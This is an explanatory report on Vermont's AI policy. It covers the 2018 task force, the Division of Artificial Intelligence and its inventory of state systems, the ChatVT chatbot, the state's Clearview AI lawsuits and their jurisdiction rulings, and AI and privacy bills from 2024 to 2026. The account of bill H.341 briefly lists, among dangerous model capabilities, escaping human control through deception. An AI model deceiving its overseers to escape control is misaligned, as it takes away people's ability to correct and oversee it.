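# AI policy in Vermont: the task force, the Division of AI, the Clearview AI lawsuits and the bills since 2024

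## From the 2018 task force to the Division of Artificial Intelligence

Vermont, a state of about 650,000 people, took up artificial intelligence (AI) earlier than most American states. Its legislature, the General Assembly, set up a task force on AI in 2018 and, in 2022, an office to review the state government's own AI systems. The state has been slower to make rules for private companies, partly because of how it divides power. The General Assembly works part-time, usually from January to late spring, and bills that have not passed by the end of its two-year session die. The governor, who is elected every two years, can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Phil Scott, a Republican, became governor in 2017 and has faced Democratic majorities ever since. The attorney general is elected separately and so can sue a company without the governor's consent.

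### The task force

Representative Brian Cina of Burlington, a member of the Vermont Progressive Party, sponsored the bill that created the task force, and Scott signed it on May 21, 2018 as Act 137. The witness list on the Vermont General Assembly's *H.378 (Act 137)* (2018) page includes officials from three state agencies, a computer scientist from the University of Vermont (UVM), a student, and Bruce Duncan, the managing director of a foundation in the town of Bristol. Duncan's foundation was using a robot called Bina48 to test whether human consciousness can survive in digital storage. He told VTDigger (2019), a Vermont news site, that people could already exploit AI for unjust ends and that officials who did not understand it could let massive problems arise, a concern Cina shared.

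According to the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page, the legislature asked the task force's 14 members to study the responsible growth of Vermont's technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation of the field. They began monthly meetings in September 2018 and held five public forums. The legislature later moved their deadline from June 2019 to January 15, 2020 and allowed up to 15 meetings.

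The task force's members found that state government used little AI. They advised against new, specific regulation of AI for the time being and recommended a permanent commission and a code of ethics instead. StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’* reported that they believed regulating the technology itself would have unintended consequences. They thought a code could guide responsible use without that risk, and they hoped it would make Vermont a national leader.

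The advice to write no rules now makes more sense when read together with the proposal for a commission. AI is changing quickly, so a legislature that waits needs someone to tell it when waiting is no longer wise, and the commission was meant to do that. The case for waiting therefore depended a good deal on what kind of body the legislature would create, how independent it would be, and whether it would have any staff.

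### From a commission to an office

Cina returned with H.410, which he sponsored with Representatives Kevin Christie, Laura Sibilia and Tristan Toleno. In January 2022 the bill still followed the task force's advice and proposed a standing commission to oversee how state agencies used AI (Maruri, 2022, *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission*). By the time Scott approved the bill on May 24 (Vermont General Assembly, 2022, *H.410 (Act 132)*), it no longer included the independent commission. Act 132 instead created a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services (ADS), which runs the state government's information technology, and an advisory council alongside the division.

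A commission would have watched ADS from outside. The Division's director is instead appointed by the Secretary of Digital Services, whose agency buys, builds or runs much of the software that the Division reviews. One advantage is that reviewers close to purchasing hear about a system early, when it is easier to change, whereas a commission of part-time members might have struggled to learn what agencies were doing at all. But the same few people must also promote the technology they inspect. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives the Division the task of "overseeing and enabling the adoption" of AI.

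The Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025) notes that the Division of Artificial Intelligence began with a single position, and that ADS had used part of other employees' time to get the work done.

### How the review works

The process starts with a list. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory* section of state law, ADS must make an inventory of every automated decision system that the state government develops, uses or buys. The term covers any algorithm, with or without machine learning, that uses data analysis to make or support a government decision. The law separates systems that reach a final decision without human intervention from those that inform a human who decides. For each one, ADS must record:

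- the name, the vendor, the purpose and the decisions involved
- what the system can do, including foreseeable uses beyond the planned one
- which data go in and come out, how ADS or the vendor stores them, and who else gets access
- whether an independent third party has tested it for bias, whether it has a known bias, or whether nobody has tested it
- what it costs, what it saves and who pays

The Division then reviews the list using two questions from the Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence* chapter: does a system affect the constitutional or legal rights, duties or privileges of any Vermont resident, and could it expose the state to liability? The chapter defines AI systems as those that take in and interpret data about an environment, then act or imitate intelligent behavior toward a given goal. The definition names no technique, so it is still largely current.

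The Division also proposes a code of ethics, updated every year, for ADS to adopt, and recommends laws and rules to the legislature. By January 15 each year, it must report to legislative committees on how much the government uses AI and how that use affects residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. The report must also cover any policies needed against discrimination, including how to handle systems that have not been tested for bias.

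The AI Advisory Council advises the director and handles public outreach. The law now gives it 16 seats, many of them held by state officials. The American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont also has a seat, the chief justice appoints an expert in constitutional rights, and the state chapter of the social workers' association appoints a member with experience in ethics. The seat for the constitutional rights expert was vacant in September 2025, when Davis and Raiche showed legislators the membership in *AI Council Update* (2025).

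No one in this chain has express power to stop a system. The Division reviews, proposes and reports, and the Council gives advice. The closest substitute is an older, more general provision in the Vermont General Assembly's *Agency of Digital Services* chapter, which requires ADS to review and approve all information technology activities in state government. ADS could presumably refuse a purchase on that basis, but it is less clear how far this power extends to a system that another agency already relies on.

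The Vermont Agency of Digital Services (ADS) told the legislature early on how it would deal with a faulty system. Its *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022) describes several remedies. Staff can change the inputs, for example by entering every county except Chittenden, the largest, as "Rest of Vermont" if a system behaves oddly on counties with small populations. They can send certain cases, such as families with more than four children, to manual review. They can also check the output afterward, give caseworkers an easy way to appeal it, or retrain the model. Where continued use would do significant harm or erode trust in government, ADS wrote that it may be best to decommission all or part of the system. These remedies are sensible, but they all depend on ADS or the agency concerned choosing to act.

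In January 2026, Representatives Monique Priestley and Laura Sibilia introduced H.752, *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have required ADS to record each system's foreseeable misuse, risks to health and safety, cybersecurity weaknesses, and use of sensitive data, and whether the people affected could learn that the system was in use. More significantly, if ADS found that a system produced biased results, carried unreasonable safety risks, was open to misuse because it lacked proper safeguards, or failed to protect personal data, ADS would have had to ask the agency in writing to stop using it. The annual report would have included each request.

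Even this was only a duty to ask, and an agency could have refused. The legislature would have seen the refusal, though, which matters somewhat in a small government. BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service, shows that H.752 went to committee on January 22. The inventory law, as updated through the 2026 session, includes none of the bill's changes.

### What the inventories contain

ADS listed 11 systems in December 2022. The Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont’s Public AI Inventory Reveal?* counted 16 tools in the January 2024 inventory. The inventory ADS published in January 2026 has 26.

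These numbers are a poor measure of how much automation the state uses. ADS warned in 2022 that the legal definition would cover many minimal-risk apps, spreadsheets and personal productivity tools, and asked the legislature to narrow it. The legislature has not done so, but ADS left spam filters, spell checkers and phone assistants off its first list. The latest inventory lists 26 systems, but ADS classes only 15 of them as AI; the rest include rules-based software and ordinary statistical tools.

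One entry covers the Agency of Transportation's traffic-sign system, which uses UVM-developed software called the Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs. The agency surveys its roads once a year with a forward-facing camera. The software finds and classifies the signs in the images, tracks each one from frame to frame, and estimates its distance and bearing from the camera to work out where it stands. Staff use the resulting map of the state's signs to decide what to replace. ADS records the system as a support system and notes that UVM receives data to continue developing it. ADS also notes that the system could be trained to find guardrails or pavement markings.

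So far the process works as the legislature designed it. A resident can learn that the system exists, who made it, what data it takes in and what it is for. The Division's question about legal rights is easy to answer here, since the cameras are there to capture signs. Liability is harder to assess. If the software misses a damaged stop sign and nobody replaces it, somebody may get hurt, and the entry has no figure for how often the software misses signs. The entry's answer on bias was "Not tested" in both 2022 and 2026, which is close to meaningless for a sign detector. ADS itself argued in 2022 that bias testing does not suit every system, and proposed three new items: whether anyone monitors the outcomes, what they found, and what they fixed. The law still does not require these items, and the 2026 entry does not include them.

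One item that did change was the label for the sign system's impact on residents. In 2022 ADS labeled it "Direct" but described the impact as "None". By 2026 the label was "Indirect". The same happened to the systems that rate pavement and detect changes in land cover. Only two entries are now labeled "Direct", one for login checks and one for a group of security tools that ADS does not name.

The new label, "indirect", is reasonable for road signs but harder to defend for GenTax, the tax software that scores returns for fraud risk. ADS's entry says the system flags returns as potentially fraudulent and holds them for later processing, which a taxpayer waiting for a refund would probably call a direct effect. Nobody has tested GenTax for bias. The entry's field for other foreseeable uses contains only "nan", the code that data software leaves in an empty cell.

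Most entries, including GenTax, show no bias testing. Of the 26, 15 have "Not tested" in the bias field and five have "Unknown". A second transportation system, which does make final decisions, is among the untested. When a truck nears an open weigh station, the driver's phone triggers a lookup of the carrier's federal safety rating, and the software tells the driver to pull in or drive on, according to rates the state set in advance. None of the entries include costs. In January 2026, more than three years after its first inventory, ADS wrote that it was still gathering them.

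### The code of ethics and ChatVT

The Council and the Division have produced more written policy than the inventory suggests. Davis and Raiche date the code of ethics to 2023. It commits the state to a human-centered use of AI, distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses, and lists the traits of a good system for reviewers to consider. Guidelines followed in 2024, with an impact assessment procedure, a monitoring plan, and a standard notice, modeled on a nutrition label, for AI that makes decisions. A separate policy covers what state employees may do with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The code thus does some of what the task force wanted, but it binds state agencies only as far as ADS and their own managers enforce it, and it does not apply to private companies.

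The most visible product is ChatVT, a chatbot that ADS launched in 2024 so that state employees could use a general-purpose AI model without sending government data to an outside service. Prompts and documents stay in the state's own cloud environment. Davis and Raiche reported more than 500 weekly users in September 2025. By December, according to ADS, more than 700 employees were actively using it and 15% of the state workforce had tried it. ADS puts the cost at around $1 per user, without saying over what period, and says that no other state offers all its employees and contractors unlimited access to such a tool.

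ChatVT's inventory entry lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as the underlying model, reports that testing has found bias in it, and refers readers to the state's guidelines for ways to limit the harm. The entry may be out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the same annual report describes ChatVT as keeping pace with the industry. Read literally, H.752 could have required ADS to ask agencies to stop using its own flagship service. That is an argument against the bill's wording, because practically every large language model has some measurable bias and the text made no allowance for how serious it was or whether staff had dealt with it. It also shows how awkward it is for one agency to build, sell and review the same system.

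### The Council's extension and the governor's taskforce

In January 2025 the Council had to advise the legislature on the Council's own future. It asked to continue in two-year terms that would renew automatically. It also proposed that it and the Division become a source of education and good practice for businesses as well, but did not ask to regulate them. It wrote that any wider role would probably need money, permanent staff and legal authority that it lacked. In Act 101, a law mainly about other AI matters, the Vermont General Assembly (2026) kept an end date for the Council but moved it from June 30, 2027 to June 30, 2030. The Council had also wanted members with expertise in copyright, small business and digital privacy. The law reserves seats for health care and public education, but not for any of those three fields.

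On May 18, 2026, the day Act 101 took effect, Scott signed an executive order creating a different body, the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Taskforce. According to Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce*, it is to study how AI is changing each sector of the state's economy and draw up an agenda of "workforce, investment, and policy actions". VTDigger reported that its first assignment, due in mid-August, 90 days after the order, was to make up to five recommendations on how state government could adopt AI to serve the public better. The group is also to teach state leaders how they could use AI in their own work.

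The 2018 task force had a mandate from the legislature to consider whether Vermont should regulate AI, and it ended up with about 16 months to do so. The governor's group got three months to produce its first results, and its assignment is based on the assumption that the state will use more AI. Regulation may still fall under "policy actions", but Scott's order does not name it specifically, whereas Act 137 did. The group's work also overlaps with that of the Council, which told legislators in September 2025 that its focus was preparing Vermont's workforce for an AI economy. The taskforce's working group on economic acceleration includes Kirk Dombrowski, who co-chairs UVM's internal AI taskforce. Dombrowski told the University of Vermont that the working group's job is to identify the state's "highest-value AI opportunities" and recommend practical ways to capture them.

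## The lawsuits against Clearview AI

The Division of Artificial Intelligence has no authority over private companies. Vermont has dealt with those mainly through its attorney general, who can sue under the Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce without listing them all. The State has sued Clearview AI, a New York company that sells a search engine for faces, twice since 2020. Both cases ended over whether the court had jurisdiction, and no court has decided whether Clearview's conduct was unfair under Vermont law.

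### How the product works

Clearview scrapes public websites, including social media, which means its programs download photographs of people and record where each one appeared. Software then measures facial features in each photograph, such as the position and shape of the eyes, nose, cheekbones and jaw, and turns the measurements into a searchable biometric identifier. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns other photographs of the same person with links to the pages they came from.

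The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025) that Clearview does not itself know who the people in its database are. The linked pages supply their names. These pages may also reveal a person's friends, politics or religion, according to Circuit Judge Hamilton in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). The database held about three billion images in early 2020 and about ten billion by October 2021.

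Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. In May 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access, except in ways that comply with that state's biometric privacy law. Since then, if not earlier, it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. No state or local police agency in Vermont had used the app when the State first sued, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2020).

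### The three counts of 2020

Attorney General T.J. Donovan filed that suit in Chittenden County in March 2020, two months after *The New York Times* brought Clearview to public attention. He also asked the court to order the company to stop collecting and storing Vermonters' faces while the case went on.

In the first count, on unfair acts, Donovan alleged that Clearview had taken billions of photographs without consent, many from sites whose terms limited their use, and had included children without asking their parents. He also alleged that it had invaded people's privacy, secured their data poorly, exposed them to stalking and surveillance, and made them less free to assemble or express political views. In the second count, he listed seven statements by the company that he considered deceptive.

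The third count relied on Vermont's 2018 data broker law, which regulates businesses that collect and sell or license personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The law covers biometric data, and Clearview had registered as a broker under it. The law forbids anyone to acquire such data "through fraudulent means", or to acquire or use it for stalking, harassment, fraud or unlawful discrimination. A fraudulent acquisition also violates the Consumer Protection Act. Donovan argued that Clearview's scraping was fraudulent.

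### Judge Toor's ruling

Clearview asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. In September 2020 Judge Helen Toor of the Vermont Superior Court let most of the case continue. Her ruling, *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, is still the most detailed discussion of the dispute by any Vermont judge.

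Clearview first invoked Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The protection applies if a company runs or uses an interactive computer service, the claim is based on information from somebody else, and the claim treats the company as the publisher of that information. Both sides agreed that Clearview ran such a service. But Toor found that the State was complaining about how Clearview obtained people's photographs, what its software did with them, and what the company told the public, not about the content of the photographs, which could all have been innocent.

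The First Amendment was no defense for the deceptive statements, because it does not protect false advertising, or for poor data security, which is not speech. Toor found it harder to decide whether the app itself was speech. She compared it to a currency-trading program that a federal appeals court had declined to protect because it issued buy and sell instructions mechanically. But the app also resembles a search engine, and some courts have protected the choice and order of search results as editorial judgment.

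Toor left that question open because she thought the State would win this point either way. The State objected to what the app does, not to any message it conveys, so even if the app were speech, the suit would only have to meet intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a remedy that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. She accepted privacy as such an interest. The State estimated that its remedy would leave more than 99% of the database intact, and she presumed that Clearview could still include Vermonters who agreed.

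To delete Vermonters from its database, Clearview would have to know which faces belong to them, and the State itself alleged that the company could not remove people by region. Toor noted that a court could adjust the remedy after hearing evidence, but no hearing on the remedy followed.

Clearview also cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on the use of doctors' prescribing records. Toor answered that the earlier law had singled out drug manufacturers, whereas the Consumer Protection Act applies to businesses generally. She also did not accept that the suit violated a right to look at public web pages, because Clearview could still view them and the dispute was about what it did afterward.

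Clearview next argued that it had no legal notice that it could not scrape faces. Toor thought the Consumer Protection Act would serve little purpose if legislators had to update it for every invention. The main advantage of suing under a general consumer law is that the State does not have to wait for a statute on facial recognition.

The price is that somebody must decide what "unfair" means. Vermont courts generally consider three factors:

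- whether the practice offends public policy, as found in statutes, court decisions or similar sources
- whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers

Toor treated these as independent, so the State did not need to prove all three. She found a public policy favoring privacy in earlier court decisions, including Vermont cases that had at least implicitly recognized a right to sue over intrusions into private life. She also found that collecting and analyzing faces without consent, if proved, would be oppressive or unscrupulous.

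Clearview wanted Toor to require substantial injury, as federal law does. The federal test also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Toor thought the complaint could survive even under this test. She called it "spurious at best" to suggest that people could protect themselves by not uploading photographs, since others often upload pictures of them. She could not judge the benefits from the complaint alone. The benefits may be the hardest part of the State's case, because the federal judge in Illinois who handled the class actions against Clearview found that the database had helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused.

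The deception claim required the State to show that a statement was likely to mislead a consumer who read it reasonably, and was important enough to affect that person's conduct. Clearview argued that Vermonters were not its consumers, because they had bought nothing. Toor replied that only private lawsuits require a purchase, and that the attorney general can act for the wider public.

Toor kept six of the seven statements in the case. Clearview told the public in its privacy policy that they could have their data erased under certain conditions, but the State alleged that this right came from European law and did not apply to Americans. Clearview claimed an accuracy of 98.6% to 99.6% without giving evidence or a standard benchmark, and took credit for helping New York police with cases in which the police denied using it. It also said that its app was only for law enforcement and security,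 while allegedly giving access to universities, investors and reporters and encouraging users to "run wild" with their searches. Toor dropped only the assurance that Clearview's data processing did not unduly affect people's rights, which she considered a legal opinion rather than a statement of fact.

The data broker count failed completely. Toor agreed that Clearview's data fell under the 2018 law but rejected the State's argument that any unfair or deceptive practice counted as "fraudulent means". She wrote that this reading would make the clause forbid almost nothing beyond what the Consumer Protection Act already forbade. She gave "fraud" its traditional meaning, which requires a misrepresentation. She compared Clearview to someone who sneaks an item out of a store, which may be theft and may break the store's rules but does not involve lying to anyone.

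Part of the problem was how the State had written its complaint. Its lawyers argued that Clearview's scraping programs had misrepresented their purpose to websites, but the complaint did not allege this. Toor could also imagine Clearview's deceptive statements leading people to leave their photographs online, but the State had not alleged that either, or given dates showing that the statements came first. Even so, the ruling exposed a gap in the law, because a broker that takes data without consent does not violate the fraud clause if it does so openly and tells no lies.

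### The wrong county

The State later asked for summary judgment, a decision in its favor without a trial. Toor denied the request in December 2023, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023). She wrote that technology was changing "too quickly, and with it the norms of society". She held that she could not decide from the filings alone whether Clearview had violated the Act, but the case never went to trial.

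By May 2024 the judge had dismissed the State's case against Clearview because Chittenden County was the wrong venue. In 2020 Toor had accepted the State's allegation that Clearview did business there, but only for the purposes of an early motion. Charity Clark, Donovan's former chief of staff and by then attorney general, had to explain the outcome to a Senate committee after a legislator said that a state lawyer had failed to appear in court. Clark (2024) wrote that this was wrong and that the judge had dismissed the case on venue alone. Because Vermont courts cannot transfer a case to another county, the State would have to file again in Washington County.

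### The federal class settlement

Private plaintiffs had also sued Clearview in federal court. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a class settlement that would pay people in the database based on a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. Vermont led a group of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia that opposed the settlement because it would not stop Clearview from collecting images of faces and because 39.1% of the money would go to the lawyers.

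On July 13, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the settlement. It would have given Illinois residents ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else, including most Vermonters, one. The court vacated it because nobody in the negotiations had represented that last group alone. Judge Hamilton wrote that differences in state law might well justify unequal shares, but that the people with the smallest shares needed their own representatives. He did not accept that a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview's business. The case has gone back to the lower court, so the settlement currently gives Vermonters neither money nor protection.

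### The second suit

Clark sued again in April 2025, in Washington County, where the attorney general officially resides (Vermont Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025). The new complaint had a single count, for unfair acts, and left out the claims about deceptive statements and the data broker law.

This time Clearview argued that Vermont courts had no personal jurisdiction, meaning no power over the company itself. The grounds Toor listed in 2020 do not include that defense. Defendants generally lose it if they leave it out of their first motion, so the venue dismissal probably weakened the State's position as well as delaying the case, because a new suit let Clearview file a new first motion.

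Constitutional due process limits when a state court can hear a case against an out-of-state company. The State conceded that Clearview was not based in Vermont or otherwise at home there, so Vermont courts could not hear just any claim against it. The State therefore had to show that Clearview had deliberately sought the benefits of doing business in Vermont, and that the State's claims arose from or related to those dealings. It had to support this with evidence and could not rely on the complaint alone.

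Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court dismissed *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025) in December 2025. He considered four contacts the State had put forward.

The State relied mostly on the fact that Clearview's database contained Vermonters' data. Richardson accepted that it probably did but found no sign that Clearview had aimed its collection at Vermont or carried it out there. Under US Supreme Court precedent, courts look at a company's own dealings with a state, and having information about its residents is not enough. He added that this connection would disappear as soon as a person moved away.

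The State also pointed to the US Department of Homeland Security, a Clearview customer with an office in Vermont. Richardson answered that the department's presence in Vermont did not count as Clearview's. The State had not shown that the Vermont office used the product, and in any case its claims were mainly about collecting and keeping data, not how one customer used it.

Clearview had once offered a free trial to Northfield Savings Bank, a Vermont business. The offer was modest evidence that Clearview had looked for customers in the state, but the bank apparently never became one. Richardson considered the offer too isolated to count.

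The remaining contact was Clearview's 2020 registration as a data broker, which the State presented as an admission that the company deliberately collected Vermonters' information. Richardson relied instead on testimony, submitted by the State, that Clearview registered because it thought the law required it to. He found that registering was not business activity in Vermont and that the four contacts were no stronger together than separately.

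Richardson's reasoning about registration could also affect other data brokers. Vermont's registry shows the public which companies trade in personal data, but under that reasoning, joining it does not by itself give the state's courts jurisdiction over a company. A broker with no customers in Vermont could register as required and still be outside the courts' jurisdiction if the attorney general sued over the rest of its business. Richardson's decision is only a trial court ruling, though, and the Vermont Supreme Court has not decided the question for a company like Clearview.

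### Why Instagram was different

The Vermont Supreme Court had recently decided the question of jurisdiction for a company with users in Vermont. In 2023 Clark sued Meta, the owner of Instagram, over features that she said it had designed to addict teenagers. Meta argued that Instagram was available everywhere and was not aimed at Vermont. The court rejected this argument in August 2025. Justice Carroll (2025), in *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, pointed to more than 40,000 Vermont teenagers who used Instagram monthly and at least 29,000 who used it daily. They had agreed to let Meta collect their data, and Meta sold advertising to Vermont businesses that wanted to reach them. Meta had also studied how Vermont teenagers used the app.

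Carroll relied on a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court let a plaintiff sue *Hustler* magazine in New Hampshire, where it sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month. A company that steadily exploits a state's market can expect to be sued there over harm its business causes, even if it operates the same way everywhere else. Carroll also held that such a company does not need a physical presence in the state to be sued there.

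At a hearing in November 2025, Richardson said that the Meta decision "moves the ball significantly forward" on jurisdiction over online businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Vermont judge weighs jurisdiction claims in lawsuit against Clearview AI*. But he found nothing comparable in Clearview's case, because the company had no contracts or other dealings with the people in its photographs. In May 2026 he applied the Meta decision to TikTok and let Clark's suit against it proceed. TikTok had pointed out that, unlike Meta, it had not studied Vermonters in particular. Richardson replied in *State of Vermont v. TikTok Inc* (Vermont Superior Court, 2026) that this made no difference, because TikTok had thousands of users in the state and sold access to them.

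Meta took the issue to the US Supreme Court in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), but the Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons. In a VTDigger story republished by Valley News (2026), Tejas Narechania, who directs a law and technology center at the University of California, Berkeley, warned against reading too much into the order because the Court might return to the issue later. Meta has since settled. In *Vermont to Receive $92.7 Million in Settlement With Meta*, Novak (2026) reported on August 26 that the settlement was the state's largest ever with a single company.

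### Clark's reply and the position in late 2026

Clark told VTDigger that Richardson had wrongly focused on Clearview's dealings with a customer, when the company sells people's faces, probably including those of several hundred thousand Vermonters. "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased," she said. Clearview replied that it does not operate in Vermont and that courts should judge only companies with which they have a meaningful connection.

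Clark's objection has some force. Meta asks its users to accept its terms, which helped bring it into a Vermont court. Clearview never asked anyone, which is what the State complains about, and its lack of dealings with Vermonters became its defense. But if having a resident's photograph were enough for jurisdiction, almost any company that gathers data from the open web could face a lawsuit in every state. Limits on jurisdiction exist partly so that companies can predict where they can be sued.

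Clark said in December 2025 that her office was considering its options. It is unclear whether the office appealed. Richardson mentioned no appeal when he cited the Clearview dismissal in his TikTok ruling five months later, but that is weak evidence. There is also no clear sign of a third state suit. The State could perhaps sue in New York, where Clearview has its headquarters and jurisdiction would not be a problem, but it would have to persuade a court there to apply Vermont's law.

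Richardson wrote that the State's concerns seemed to call for a legislative or administrative response, and Clark also called on the legislature to act. In its 2026 session, the legislature took up a consumer privacy law and changes to the data broker law. A statute might work where the lawsuits did not. Hamilton noted that when new biometric privacy laws in states such as California and Virginia required it, Clearview either let residents opt out or stopped doing business there. But if the company refused to follow a Vermont law, the attorney general would still have to find a court with the power to enforce it.

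## Bills on AI companies and consumer data, 2024 to 2026

Judge Richardson thought that Vermont needed a statute for companies like Clearview. Representative Monique Priestley, a Democrat with a background in data management, had already introduced two bills on AI companies in January 2024. Both bills went against the 2018 task force's advice not to write new rules yet.

### Priestley's two bills

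The first, H.710, largely mirrored a bill in Virginia, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation frameworks emerge in Va., Vt* (2024). It covered generative AI and high-risk systems, meaning those that make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance, credit and criminal justice. Developers would have had to make sure their systems did not discriminate and to assess the harm those systems might do. Deployers would also have had to protect people from discrimination.

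Priestley drafted the second bill, H.711, with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harmful effects of new technology. The group had looked for sponsors in Vermont because of the state's reputation in consumer law. H.711 would have imposed a duty of care on developers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems. These included general-purpose models that posed serious risks and had at least 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Priestley considered this bill the priority.

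BSA, a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, cautiously welcomed both bills. It had long wanted laws that treat developers and deployers differently and require impact assessments, but it told Pluribus News that the bills needed changes before they would work in practice.

### A lender's credit-scoring tool

H.710 would have treated software that scores loan applicants, for example, as high-risk because it helps decide who gets credit. The software company, as developer, would have had to prevent discrimination and write an impact assessment. A Vermont lender that bought the software, as deployer, would have had to protect its applicants.

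Priestley turned these duties into a detailed procedure in the bill's successor, Vermont General Assembly's *H.340* (2025). Before scoring anyone, the lender would have had to tell the applicant which characteristics the tool measures, how it measures them and why they matter for a loan. After the decision, the lender would have had to give the main reasons, explain how much the score contributed, and describe what the applicant could do to get a different answer next time. The applicant could then have appealed to a trained person who had taken no part in the first decision and whom the lender could not punish for reversing it. The lender would have had 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension.

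An independent auditor would have tested the tool before its first use, again after six months, and at least every 18 months after that. Anyone who had done other work for the company in the past year could not have been the auditor, and the auditor could not have used an automated decision system in the audit. If the auditor found discrimination, the developer would have had to withdraw the tool until a second audit showed that the problem was gone. The attorney general would have published the audits online and enforced the rules under the Consumer Protection Act. Applicants harmed by a violation could also have used that act's remedies.

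The weak point of H.340 was its definition of discrimination, which covered any "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person on the basis of age, race, sex or another protected trait. A credit score that rewards a long credit history tends to favor older applicants. The bill had exceptions for testing, for efforts to increase diversity and for private clubs, but none for differences that reflect how likely people are to repay. A court might have read "on the basis of" narrowly enough to exclude ordinary credit scores, but lenders and auditors would not have known until a court ruled.

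### A model with 12 billion parameters

A general-purpose text model with 12 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, is above the size threshold in H.711, which Priestley kept in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025). To count as a "dual-use foundational model", it would also have had to be good at seriously dangerous tasks, or easy to modify so that it became good at them. The examples in H.341 are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

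The threshold would have mattered less in practice than it seems, because H.341 also classed every generative AI system as inherently dangerous, whatever its size. The bill would therefore have covered this model even if the model could do nothing alarming. The exemption for small businesses, as the federal government defines them, would have mattered more. It would have spared local firms a lot of paperwork, but it fits oddly in a bill about dangerous capabilities, since a small company can also release a dangerous model.

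Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test it to a standard at least as strict as the AI Risk Management Framework, guidelines from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework describes how to manage risk but sets no passing scores, so companies and courts could easily have disagreed about whether a test was good enough. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid nine kinds of foreseeable harm, including crime, discrimination, psychological injury and violations of intellectual property.

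Anyone who deployed the model in Vermont would have had to send the Division of Artificial Intelligence a safety and impact assessment before launch and every two years after. If a company failed to file, the Division would have ordered it to do so and, after 45 days, reported it to the attorney general, who could sue. People harmed by a violation could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages if the violation was intentional. A company that had followed the rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

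H.341 would have given the Division its first role in regulating private companies. The Division, which began with one position, would have had to review an assessment of nearly every chatbot and image generator that a large company offered in Vermont, but the bill included no money for staff.

### What happened to the bills

The House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development received H.710 and H.711 on January 9, 2024 and held no meetings on either, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *H.710* (2024) and *H.711* (2024) pages. The same committee took up their successors, H.340 and H.341, on April 1, 2025, and Priestley is the only speaker on the agenda for H.340. LegiList's *H.340* (2025) page still showed that bill in committee in late April 2026, and BillTrack50 lists H.341 as dead as of May 29, 2026. Both bills expired with the two-year session.

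Priestley introduced another bill in January 2026, this time with 17 co-sponsors. Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) reused the language about inherently dangerous systems but focused on liability. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is its referral, again to the commerce committee, on January 28.

### The privacy bill and the veto

A consumer privacy bill, H.121, got much further. Its lead sponsor was Representative Michael Marcotte, a Republican, and Attorney General Clark called herself "one of the original authors of H.121" in *A data privacy law for all of us*. The bill would have regulated personal data rather than AI specifically, but it would have affected any company that builds or runs AI systems on Vermonters' data.

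The General Assembly passed H.121 on May 10, 2024. The bill built on Connecticut's privacy law and went further in several places, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explained in *Peak Privacy* (2024). It borrowed its limits on data collection from Maryland, which limits collection to what a company needs to provide the product or service a customer requests. Most states let companies collect what they need for any purpose they have disclosed, so a company can often collect more by disclosing more purposes in its privacy policy. H.121 also banned the sale of sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers and biometric data, even with the person's consent.

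The most disputed part was the private right of action. An earlier draft would have let individuals claim fixed sums without proving a loss. By the time the bill passed, its supporters had cut this back considerably. According to the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor’s Veto of H.121* (2024), individuals could have sued:

- only over sensitive data, and only for damages they had actually suffered
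- only companies that held data on at least 100,000 consumers
- generally only after the company had had 45 to 90 days to correct the problem
- only until 2027, when the right would have expired unless the legislature renewed it

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Veto in Vermont* (2024) adds that data brokers were open to such suits as well.

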